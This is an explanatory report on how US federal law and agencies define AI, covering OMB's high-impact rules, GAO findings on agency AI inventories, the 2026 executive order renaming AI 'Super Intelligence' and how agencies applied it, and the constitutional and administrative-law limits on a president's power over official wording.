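If a system counts as AI, the agency's main duty is to report it. The agency has further duties if the use is also "high-impact". M-25-21 defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The agency then has to test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, keep suitable human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal, and take feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI function unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing.

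OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact, from controlling traffic to assessing asylum seekers. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact has to explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

M-25-21 describes high-impact AI as serving as "a principal basis" for a decision, but M-25-22, OMB's memorandum on buying AI, issued the same day, uses "the primary basis". If a test score and an interview count equally towards a decision, the score is a principal basis but hardly the primary one. M-25-21's wording should prevail because M-25-22 cites it for the meaning, but a purchasing officer who reads only M-25-22 could apply a narrower test.

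Hiring shows how differently the phrase can be interpreted. Pre-employment screening and hiring are on OMB's list. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants, or checks quality before a job offer, probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person makes the real judgment and the software only helps. They are harder to reconcile if the software ranks 5,000 applications and the hiring manager reads the top 50, because the ranking then decides the outcome for everyone else. OMB told agencies that a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision.

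### Presidents used the other definition

Presidents' preference for the Title 15 definition had put their orders out of step with their own budget office well before the naming order.

| Executive order | Meaning of "AI" | Narrower category | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14110, October 2023 (Biden) | Title 15 | "Dual-use foundation model" | Revoked January 2025 |
| 14179, January 2025 (Trump) | Title 15 | None | In force |
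| 14409, June 2026 (Trump) | Not defined | "Covered frontier model" | In force |

Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, directed OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, and Trump's order 14179 directed OMB to revise it. OMB issued a memorandum each time, and both used the defense definition because it is the one in the statutes that require the guidance and the inventories.

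The mismatch caused little trouble, partly because the orders did not rely much on the general definition. Biden's order put its main reporting duty on developers of dual-use foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that were good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice create a biological weapon, or could easily be made so. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, companies could tell from their own records whether the duty applied, because it covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

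In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump replaced the public numerical threshold with a classified one. The director of the National Security Agency uses secret benchmarks to decide how capable at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary scheme, developers can ask the government whether their models qualify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order does not define the category, and the deadline for defining it is 1 August 2026.

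The same order uses "AI" throughout without defining it, and in most places the omission makes no difference. For example, it tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Older statutes define that crime without mentioning AI, so a prosecutor would not need to prove that the software used was AI.

### A standards body and two regulators

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, uses another definition. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 describes an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that can generate outputs for a given set of objectives. NIST adapted this from the 2019 OECD text and an international standard. Unlike Congress's definition in Title 15, it does not require that people define the objectives, and it lists predictions, recommendations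 and decisions only as examples of outputs. An image generator or an agent that sets its own goals therefore fits NIST's definition more easily. The definition has no legal force, but many companies base their internal policies on the framework.

Regulators usually define a narrower term that suits their powers. A 2020 OMB memorandum on regulating AI outside government listed the five parts of the defense definition for them, and M-25-22 still refers agencies to the 2020 memorandum. But an agency's power to regulate comes from its own statutes, which may not mention AI.

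The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes its general description of AI from Title 15, but its guidance on medical devices uses the term "AI-enabled device software function". This means software that is a medical device, or part of one, and that uses at least one AI model to achieve its intended purpose. Software's intended purpose determines whether it is a device, so the FDA can regulate a program that reads X-rays for broken bones whether it uses a trained model or hand-written rules. If the program uses a trained model, the FDA also asks about the training data and later changes to the model. By contrast, the AI duties in OMB's memoranda do not apply to rule-based programs.

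The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) started from the word "artificial" in a law that Congress had not written with AI in mind. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 act. That August it proposed a definition of "AI-generated call" covering any technology that produces a voice or text for an outbound call using computation or machine learning, including predictive algorithms and large language models. This definition is broad enough to cover methods that OMB might exclude as rule-based. The breadth makes sense for a regulator of telephone calls, since the person who answers cannot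 tell how the software works.

The National Archives, which decides what records agencies must keep, almost entirely avoids defining AI. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, uses "AI materials" to mean the inputs, outputs, data, software and audit trails involved in using AI. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A chatbot's summary may become one if an agency circulates it or relies on it for a decision, so an archivist mainly needs to know how people used the document.

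### What auditors found in the inventories

In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the AI inventories that 23 large civilian agencies had prepared for fiscal year 2022. Twenty of the agencies reported a total of about 1,200 uses, most of them still in planning and about 200 in operation. Five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use, and the other 15 gave incomplete or inaccurate data.

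GAO linked the problem to the lack of a common definition of AI. Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) reported that GAO wrote, "Even within the government, definitions vary", and noted that two federal statutes define AI differently. The evidence for this link is fairly thin, because many of the faults were blank fields and duplicate entries, which a common definition would not have prevented. However, two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

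GAO found a clearer case two months later at the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity, but one, a tool called Automated Scoring and Feedback, "did not have the characteristics of AI", according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). GAO said the error raised questions about the reliability of the whole inventory. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but the department evidently published the tool's entry without checking it against the definition.

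In July 2025 GAO reported that the AI uses listed by 11 selected agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282. Agencies clearly adopted more generative AI, but the totals also rise when officials report more fully, and GAO's earlier findings suggest that previous reporting was far from complete. Agencies had to publish their 2025 lists by 28 January 2026. Totals from different years may not be comparable, because some may include the 20 common uses and others may not.

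An agency can have a definition of AI without knowing which of its employees work on it. In another December 2023 report, GAO found that the Defense Department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce, assigned anyone responsibility for doing so, or set a timetable. The department had a statutory definition of AI written for its own use, but it could not say how many AI workers it had or how many more it needed. M-25-21 describes "AI and AI-enabling roles" for civilian agencies, but the description may be too broad to help much with counting. It covers anyone whose major duties include important contributions to successful and responsible AI, and its examples include economists, lawyers and behavioural scientists as well as engineers.

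The latest criticism is about how an agency classifies uses it already accepts as AI. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, said the agency should classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general also said the SBA needed an AI governance board, which M-25-21 had required of large agencies by July 2025. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes decisions on loan applications. If the SBA misclassified a tool that served as a principal basis for those decisions, a rejected applicant could miss out on the human review and appeal that OMB's rules are supposed to provide.

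## What does the 2026 order on "Super Intelligence" say, and how have agencies applied it?

President Trump objected to the term "artificial intelligence" at least fourteen months before the naming order. In July 2025, at the launch of his administration's AI Action Plan, he told the audience that he couldn't stand the name because the technology was "pure genius". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, recalls taking this for one of the president's improvised remarks. But Trump raised the matter again in December 2025, while signing an order against state AI laws, and suggested "supreme intelligence".

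### From a poll to a signature

On 19 September 2026 Trump opened a poll on Truth Social, his social network, with options including superior, extreme and supreme intelligence. He posted several such polls, and "superior intelligence" won at least one, according to the Axios reporter Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. In another, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, places that vote after Trump had announced his choice at the United Nations. If that sequence is right, his followers approved a name he had already picked. The voters were people who follow the president and chose to vote, so the 65% does not measure public opinion.

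On 22 September, the president told the UN General Assembly that all United States documents would from then on use "super" in place of "artificial", and that he hoped the rest of the world's documents would too. He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also wondered whether he had the power to make the change, saying, "Maybe I do, and maybe I don't." In the same speech, he rejected international control of the technology and promised to encourage its growth. Axios asked the White House whether he was referring to superintelligence in its established sense, but did not get an immediate answer.

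On 23 September, within a day of the order, the State Department's international organizations bureau, which handles relations with bodies such as the UN, told its diplomats to use the new term in all communications, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). The instruction covered American negotiating positions as well as speeches and press material. The same day, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke about "SI" to the UN Security Council at a meeting on artificial intelligence and international security, which the United States couldn't rename.

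Trump signed the naming order on 29 September and then posted two pages of it on Truth Social. The second page showed the signatures of six technology executives next to his own: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Their signatures have no legal effect, since an executive order needs only the president's. The order is at volume 91, page 63129 of the *Federal Register* (document number 2026-20321).

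### The reasons the White House gives

The order opens by arguing that the name "artificial intelligence" undersells American technology, which now far exceeds what people had in mind when the term came into use. It says that today's most capable systems, called frontier systems, do more than imitate or automate separate pieces of human thought, and that they "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and almost everything else. It concludes that the government's vocabulary should reflect what these systems can do and the opportunities they create for Americans.

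A second reason is national standing. When Newsweek asked in October why the change was needed, White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied that the United States leads the world in the technology and that the government should use a name reflecting its "full promise". *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* (Silverman, 2026) also quotes her as saying that the name reinforces the administration's focus on innovation and economic growth.

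The first argument has some merit. "Artificial" does mean "fake" in some everyday uses, as in artificial flowers, but a new drug candidate found by one of these systems is real. The name is also seventy years old, and its inventors had no working example of most of what it now covers. The historical argument is weaker. In 1955, McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Present systems may well exceed what they expected a summer workshop to produce, but they hardly exceed what they thought possible.

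The larger difficulty is that the order's reasons concern frontier systems, while the name applies to everything the Title 15 definition covers. The order's argument about creativity and scientific discovery gives no reason to call a spam filter super. It would have been more accurate to keep "AI" for the whole field and use the stronger term only for the strongest models. Trump himself has shown a little unease about the word. On 4 December he called it "much more accurate" than the old one, but said the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be careful with it.

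Some observers see other motives. Walker of Axios notes that the September campaign for a new name came amid protests over data centers, worry about jobs, and public warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that advisers had told Trump that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterms. Hendrix connects the name with the president's wish to project dominance, and quotes a later remark that whoever wins Super Intelligence wins. The timing fits an attempt to improve the technology's image, but Trump complained about the word in July 2025, long before those protests and warnings, so his dislike of it looks genuine too.

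### The order, provision by provision

The order directs executive departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The change applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material.

The instruction applies "prospectively", according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, and the firm expects the new term to appear in guidance and in invitations to bid for government work. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks whether announcements come true, adds that the order sets no deadline for agencies to switch. It concludes that a page still using "AI" does not violate the order. That is persuasive for a page written in 2024 and unchanged since, but much less so for one an agency wrote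 in November 2026, because a rule about future documents needs no deadline to apply to a new one.

Under the second half of the order's policy sentence, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the use of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in any "applicable setting". This is the oddest part of the order. Most of the text concerns what officials write, but this clause appears to concern how they respond when somebody else uses the old terms.

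On a narrow reading, it only repeats the instruction that officials should not themselves treat "AI" as a current official term. On a broad reading, they should ignore or turn away material that contains the term. The broad reading would conflict with the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to look for any records a request reasonably describes, whatever terms it uses. An agency could not, for example, ignore a journalist's request for its records about artificial intelligence. The broad reading would also be hard to reconcile with the order's own text, which has to mention "artificial intelligence" to explain what Super Intelligence is.

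Practice so far supports the narrow reading. On 13 November, with flights halted across the country, a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, whether the failure might be related to AI. "We call it 'SI' around here", Mullin replied, and then said nobody could rule anything out yet. Hendrix thought he was almost joking, but the exchange is still a fair illustration of the clause, since Mullin corrected the word and answered the question.

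The order defines Super Intelligence (SI) as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The NIH notice to grant applicants cites section 3(a) of the order for this definition. The order has no separate test, so whether a program is SI depends on whether it meets the statutory definition of AI.

The order adopts all of paragraph (3), including the second sentence, so a plain thermostat is probably not a Super Intelligence under federal policy. Wiley's summary omits that sentence, as does Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

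The official name, "Super Intelligence", is easy to get wrong, and the mistake matters because only a space and two capital letters distinguish it from the technical term "superintelligence". The introduction to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, spells the official name "superintelligence", and Giella's article does the same in places.

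The order does not alter regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other documents that the government has already issued. President Trump's earlier orders on AI keep their titles, and OMB's two 2025 memoranda still refer to AI. An agency can later change such a document through the usual procedure for that document.

The order is harder to apply to documents that mix old and new text. If an agency amends one paragraph of a regulation in 2027, the new paragraph would follow the order and use "Super Intelligence", while the paragraphs around it would still use "artificial intelligence". A careful drafter would probably keep the older term throughout, or add a line explaining that the two terms mean the same thing, because readers of legal texts tend to assume that different words have different meanings.

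The instruction applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Presidents of both parties have put these words, or close variants, into orders of every kind, so Stanciuc makes too much of them in reading them as an admission that the order may not reach very far. The phrase still has some effect. For example, Congress named the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office in the 2020 act, and the phrase allows officials who have to use the office's legal name to keep doing so. How far the president could go without the phrase is a separate question of constitutional law.

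The order's only deadline gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose legislative language defining Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. The order also requires him to recommend to the president any further steps needed to put the new definition into effect across the executive branch. The request for legislation implicitly acknowledges that the name has no statutory basis yet. On 6 December, eight days after the deadline, Giella was still giving the Title 15 definition as the official meaning of SI.

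### What agencies did

NIST, the standards agency, was among the quickest to adopt the new term. By the afternoon of 30 September, a day after the signing, its main topic page on the subject had the title "Super intelligence" and a matching web address. NIST also posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications" to include the term. Links on the retitled page still led to the "AI Risk Management Framework" and to a concept note on "Trustworthy AI".

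Ten weeks later, on 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment and described it as the successor to the "AI Risk Management Framework 1.0". NIST did not change the 2023 document's title, as the exemption for existing documents allows. Companies that based their internal policies on the first edition can therefore still cite it by its original name. Once the new edition is final, companies that want to follow it will have to use "SI" in their own documents or explain the difference in terms.

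The State Department went further than its September instruction in an internal cable that extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles throughout the department, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported on 20 October in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. The cable exempted legal language and historical records. These exemptions are fairly close to the order's own, and "historical records" is a useful clarification, since modernising the vocabulary of an old telegram would falsify it.

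NIH did not publish its notice until 23 October. The notice quotes the Title 15 definition with one change, printing "[Super] intelligence systems" where the statute refers to artificial intelligence systems. The square brackets mark the change, so nobody should be misled, but a scientist who searches the U.S. Code for the phrase won't find it. NIH did not tell applicants to change the wording of their own proposals. It directed questions to its "Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer", although the OMB memorandum that governs the role still uses the title chief AI officer.

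New projects have used the new name from the start, which is easier than renaming existing ones. Giella mentions a White House competition for children and a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has already put its name to guidance on corporate compliance.

The two names conflict in older projects. Giella looked at federal websites in early December and judged officials "mostly compliant", but she found both terms side by side at some of the largest departments. Her examples and the earlier reports show where the old term has survived. The order allows some of these uses more readily than others.

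| Where "AI" survived | What the order allows |
|---|---|
| NIST's 2023 framework and the links to it | Allowed, as an existing document |
| The White House's own site menu, in the days after the signing | Probably allowed, since the order sets no date for updating old pages |
| Names of half of the 12 Office of Science projects in an Energy Department announcement of research awards | Debatable: the announcement is new, but the names may be older |
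| Lower part of the State Department's page on Pax Silica, its program for AI supply chains | Hard to defend, because the department has already put the new term at the top |

The Energy Department's announcement of its Genesis Mission awards shows why a complete switch to the new term is awkward. The department said the awards would advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but one of the funded projects is called AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, which would become SXIS under the new term. Researchers choose such titles in their funding applications and may reuse them in papers and job advertisements, none of which the order governs. If an official renamed the project in the department's press release, it would be harder to match the award to the work.

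The State Department's page looks more like an unfinished edit. Its description calls Pax Silica the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence," but the text further down uses "AI" four times. The cable covers websites and has no exception that seems to apply here, so the department was not following its own instruction or the president's on this page.

The White House also kept using the old term. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order announced the replacement, but the site menu on the same web page had the heading "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov. Inside the Suits found the heading still in place three days after the signing. On 8 October Trump wrote on Truth Social that anyone who said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". His own staff were still using the term then, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House*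 (2026), which relayed a report by Axios.

Every example is consistent with officials working through a large editing job at different speeds, starting with the pages people were most likely to see, and none amounts to resistance. A handful of examples can't show how common the mixture of terms is across the government's many thousands of web pages. They do show that a reader in December 2026 could not assume that "AI" and "SI" on the same federal page referred to different things, or that an agency using the older term had decided to keep it.

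### The announced "ban"

On 27 October Trump went further in a Truth Social post. He asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would adopt the new name, then wrote that the government would "in short order" be "officially BANNING" the term "AI/Artificial Intelligence" from all relevant documents "and everything else".

It isn't obvious what a ban would add. The September order already directs agencies to replace the old term and not to acknowledge it. A stricter version could remove the exemptions and require agencies to rewrite old regulations and contracts, but each has its own procedure for changes. Or it could set a deadline, which would at least end the argument about old web pages. "Everything else" might mean the press and the public, whom Trump targeted in the same post, but as Silverman points out, the September order does not require businesses, researchers or journalists to stop using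 the old term.

When Newsweek asked about the post, a White House official pointed to the September order and offered no new document. Silverman treats that order as the legal backing for the "ban", and Giella, writing nearly six weeks after the post, names no later order or memorandum carrying out the ban. NIST's draft of 9 December still used the old term wherever it named the earlier framework. The ban probably remained an announcement, with agencies still working under the text of 29 September.

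Silverman compares the episode with a dispute from Trump's first term. In 2017, news reports claimed that officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been advised to avoid seven words, including "fetus" and "science-based", in budget documents. The agency's director denied that any words were banned. The reported 2017 ban was never publicly announced. The president announced the 2026 ban himself, but the document that would put it into effect is missing.

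## How far does a president's power over official wording reach?

At the United Nations, Trump wondered aloud whether he had the power to replace the word "artificial". He has that power over most of what federal officials write. He can largely choose the wording of a press release, but he can't change the wording of a statute. The hard cases are documents that officials write but whose contents Congress has prescribed.

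### What a president can order

Article II of the Constitution gives the president "the executive Power" and makes him responsible for seeing that officials carry out the laws faithfully. Telling subordinates which word to use in a letter is well within that supervisory role. Orders normally cite the authority behind them, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* notes, but the citation is often a stock phrase. Trump's first AI order of his second term, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), named no statute in its citation of authority and relied on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". It also borrowed the Title 15 definition "for the purposes of this order", which a president can always do because the definition then applies only to that order.

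Congress has separately given the heads of executive departments power, under 5 U.S.C. 301, to make rules for their employees' conduct and for the "custody, use, and preservation" of department records. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court treated this as a "housekeeping statute", which lets a secretary run a department but not impose duties on the public. The secretary of state can therefore require diplomats to write "SI" in their cables, but the statute doesn't let him control the wording companies use when they write to the department.

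Scholars disagree about whether the president may direct a decision that Congress has assigned to a department head. Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that courts should normally assume the president may. Peter Strauss answered in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007) that the president may supervise the officer but the decision remains the officer's. The dispute matters a lot for decisions such as setting a pollution limit but hardly matters for vocabulary, because few statutes ask a secretary to exercise independent judgment about a word, and the president could immediately fire a secretary who refused to say "SI".

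The First Amendment does little to limit the president's power over official wording either. Pleasant Grove, Utah, had a Ten Commandments monument in a public park but refused to let Summum, a religious group, put up a monument to its Seven Aphorisms. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court held that permanent monuments in the park were the city's own speech, even if private donors had paid for them, and that the Free Speech Clause does not regulate a government's own speech. By that reasoning, nobody has a constitutional right to make NIST write "AI". But the justices also said that other laws may limit what officials say, and the ruling does not give the president authority to issue the naming order.

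Civil servants have little more room to object. The Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that public employees who speak as part of their jobs do not speak as private citizens. A NIST engineer can write "artificial intelligence" on a personal blog but can't insist on it in an agency report. It is less certain whether the rule covers government scientists who publish papers under their own names, because the Court left open how it applies to scholarship.

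### What he cannot do alone

Only a statute can amend or repeal another statute. The usual authority for this is *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after his student visa expired, but the House of Representatives reversed their decision under a law that let either chamber do so alone. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement, holding that Congress can alter legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. The Court added that amending or repealing a statute takes the same steps as enacting one.

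The Supreme Court applied the rule to a president in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The Line Item Veto Act of 1996 had let presidents cancel individual spending and tax provisions after signing them into law. President Clinton cancelled one that benefited New York's hospitals and health workers and another that benefited farmers' cooperatives. The Court held that he had in effect amended two statutes, which the Constitution gives presidents no power to do, even though Congress had expressly permitted the cancellations. Trump has no such permission to edit the U.S. Code, so the words "artificial intelligence" will stay in Title 15 until Congress replaces them.

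Regulations are easier to change than statutes, but the agency must repeat the rulemaking process, and some statutes require more than notice and comment. For many of its consumer protection rules, for example, the Federal Trade Commission must also offer an informal hearing.

Agencies might be able to apply the naming order to their regulations without public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets an agency skip comment for "good cause", including when comment is "unnecessary", and agencies regularly use this exception to correct addresses and update office names. An agency could argue that replacing "AI" with "SI" is the same kind of edit. The argument is reasonable if the regulation already uses the Title 15 definition. It is much weaker if the regulation uses another one, because the edit might then change which systems the rule covers, and the affected companies would have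 something to comment on.

### A change of name and a change of scope

The law treats renaming a category very differently from changing what it covers. On its face, the naming order changes only the name. In its alert, Wiley interprets the order as not changing the scope of federal law unless Congress amends the statutes.

The standard test courts use for presidential power comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with a strike about to halt production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has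 decided otherwise. The table applies his three categories to official wording.

| What Congress has done | A change of name | A change of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised it | A secretary relabels the department's own papers | The secretary of defense defines AI for the department's use, as section 238(f) told him to |
| Said nothing | The White House names a new competition for children | A president redefines "covered frontier model", a term from his own order |
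| Decided otherwise | A president renames an office whose name is in a statute | Officials leave spam filters out of the AI inventory that a statute requires |

Most of the naming order falls in the first two rows. It does not cover most of the third row because it limits the new term to "non-statutory" material.

An agency could still change the scope by accident. Suppose OMB's next instructions for the yearly inventories ask agencies to list their uses of "SI" and, following the naming order, define the term by Title 15. The law behind the inventories uses the 2019 defense definition, which covers an agent that pursues only goals nobody gave it. Under the Title 15 definition, that agent might drop off the list. OMB would then have narrowed a duty that Congress imposed, though it meant only to update its vocabulary. It can avoid the problem by keeping "AI" or by defining "SI" in that document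 with the five parts of the defense definition.

Presidents occasionally win in Jackson's weakest category, and the best example concerns a word in an official document. In 2002 Congress told the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace in the passport of any American born in Jerusalem who asked for it. Presidents George W. Bush and Obama refused, because the United States had not recognised any country's sovereignty over the city. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with the executive, holding that the president alone decides which foreign governments and borders to recognise, and that Congress could not make him contradict his position in a passport.

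*Zivotofsky* is a poor precedent for renaming AI "Super Intelligence" because it depended on the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign sovereigns, and he has no comparable power over the names of technologies. Trump could perhaps claim more freedom over what his diplomats say abroad than over what the Energy Department prints at home, but the decision would support that claim only for statements about foreign sovereignty.

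### What "to the maximum extent permitted by law" saves

Lawyers call this phrase a savings clause. It limits officials to what the law allows, and courts have disagreed about how much it protects an order from legal challenge.

In *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), unions challenged an order by President George W. Bush as unlawful. The order barred federal agencies, and recipients of federal construction money, from requiring or forbidding agreements with unions on building projects. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, partly because Bush had told agencies to act only "to the extent permitted by law". If an agency later applied the order unlawfully, someone could challenge that decision, but the possibility alone did not justify blocking the whole policy.

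In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a similar clause failed to save an order from Trump's first term. Trump had directed officials to deny federal grants to "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that Congress had not authorised this condition. The government argued that the order required only what was "consistent with law". Two of the three judges thought this reading would leave the order with almost no effect, and held that a savings clause like this can't override a clear command.

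The difference seems to be whether officials can obey lawfully. A construction agency could stay neutral about union agreements without breaking any law, but a grant official could not withhold money from San Francisco on the president's terms without making a decision that belongs to Congress. The Supreme Court has recently leaned towards the approach in *Allbaugh*. In *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025), it let an order on shrinking the federal workforce go ahead while a lawsuit continued. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed, noting that the order told agencies to plan cuts "consistent with applicable law" and that no specific plan was before the Court.

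By this measure, the naming order as a whole is safe from legal challenge, because an official can fully obey it by using "SI" in speeches and "AI" wherever a law fixes the term. The refusal to "acknowledge" the old term is more open to challenge, but only if someone uses it to reject a records request or an application.

The clause does not protect an official who breaks the law while carrying out the order. A secretary who put unlawful wording on a form could not defend the form by pointing out that the president had asked only for lawful changes.

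### Who could sue

A challenger would first need someone to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue over agencies' final actions, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency. Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the 1990 census because the Commerce Department counted overseas military personnel in their home states. The commerce secretary only reported the figures to the president, and the president's own report to Congress had the legal effect, so the Court found no final agency action to review. It still left room to challenge a president's acts as unconstitutional.

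People can also sue the officials who carry out an order. In 1995 Clinton ordered agencies not to buy from companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Business groups sued the labor secretary, and in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) the appeals court in Washington heard the case without relying on the APA and found that the order conflicted with federal labor law. A company that lost government work for writing "AI" in its bid might bring a similar suit, although the naming order does not tell agencies to penalize anyone for the words they use.

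Most complaints would fail earlier because the plaintiff has no injury. A federal plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete harm that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Disliking a word isn't enough. An agency's action must also be final, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) requires a completed decision with legal consequences. No one has identified any legal consequences of NIST's new page title.

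A person who thinks the name is misleading could instead ask an agency for a correction under the Information Quality Act, a provision from 2000 that makes agencies set standards for the accuracy of what they publish. The agency would presumably refuse. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the provision gives private parties no enforceable right to have information corrected.

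### *Doctors for America*, a case about deleted words

The most useful recent precedent involves Executive Order 14168, another order about language, which Trump signed on 20 January 2025. It told agencies to stop promoting what he called "gender ideology". Nine days later the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies to take down web pages and other public material that promoted it. The City of San Francisco, which later joined a lawsuit over the instruction, notes that it also covered social media.

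Agencies had 48 hours to remove the pages. By early February, health agencies had taken down pages on HIV, tuberculosis and teenage depression and had put some back with certain words missing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Court finds HHS wrongly scrubbed agency webpages*. Doctors for America, a nonprofit organisation of physicians and medical trainees, sued on 4 February. Its members regularly used the pages to treat patients and do research, according to the first opinion in the case, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. On 11 February Judge John Bates ordered the agencies to restore the pages by the end of the day.

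The government could raise its main defences in almost any lawsuit over official wording. In the *Defendants Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), its lawyers argued that the doctors had no injury that a court could trace to a missing page or to a banner on a restored one. They also denied that OPM's "initial guidance" was a final agency action. Doctors for America's *Reply in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2025) answered that the memorandum was final, that it had caused the removals, and that a ruling against it would help the doctors.

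On 2 July 2025, Bates ruled that doctors who depended on the pages in their daily work had standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*. He found that OPM had exceeded its statutory authority. He also found OPM's memorandum and the health department's follow-up "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's term for decisions that an agency hasn't properly reasoned, because staff got two days or less to comply and nobody gave detailed reasons. The doctors won two of their three counts and lost the third.

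In his 46-page opinion, Bates called the process "slapdash", as Law&Crime reported, and criticized an attitude of "remove first and assess later", according to Healthcare Dive. He also rejected the idea that the president's order excused the agencies, writing that an executive order "does not absolve agencies of their obligations to follow the law".

The government had warned that losing would threaten its freedom to choose "what to say and what not to say", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge vacates Trump administration's removal of health web pages*. Bates agreed that the government "is free to say what it wants", in a passage that Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies’ Webpages, Data* also quotes, but he wrote that when it acts it has to stay within its authority and follow the procedures that Congress has set. *Summum* also left room for this distinction between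 the government's constitutional freedom to choose its message and the administrative law that controls how an agency does so.

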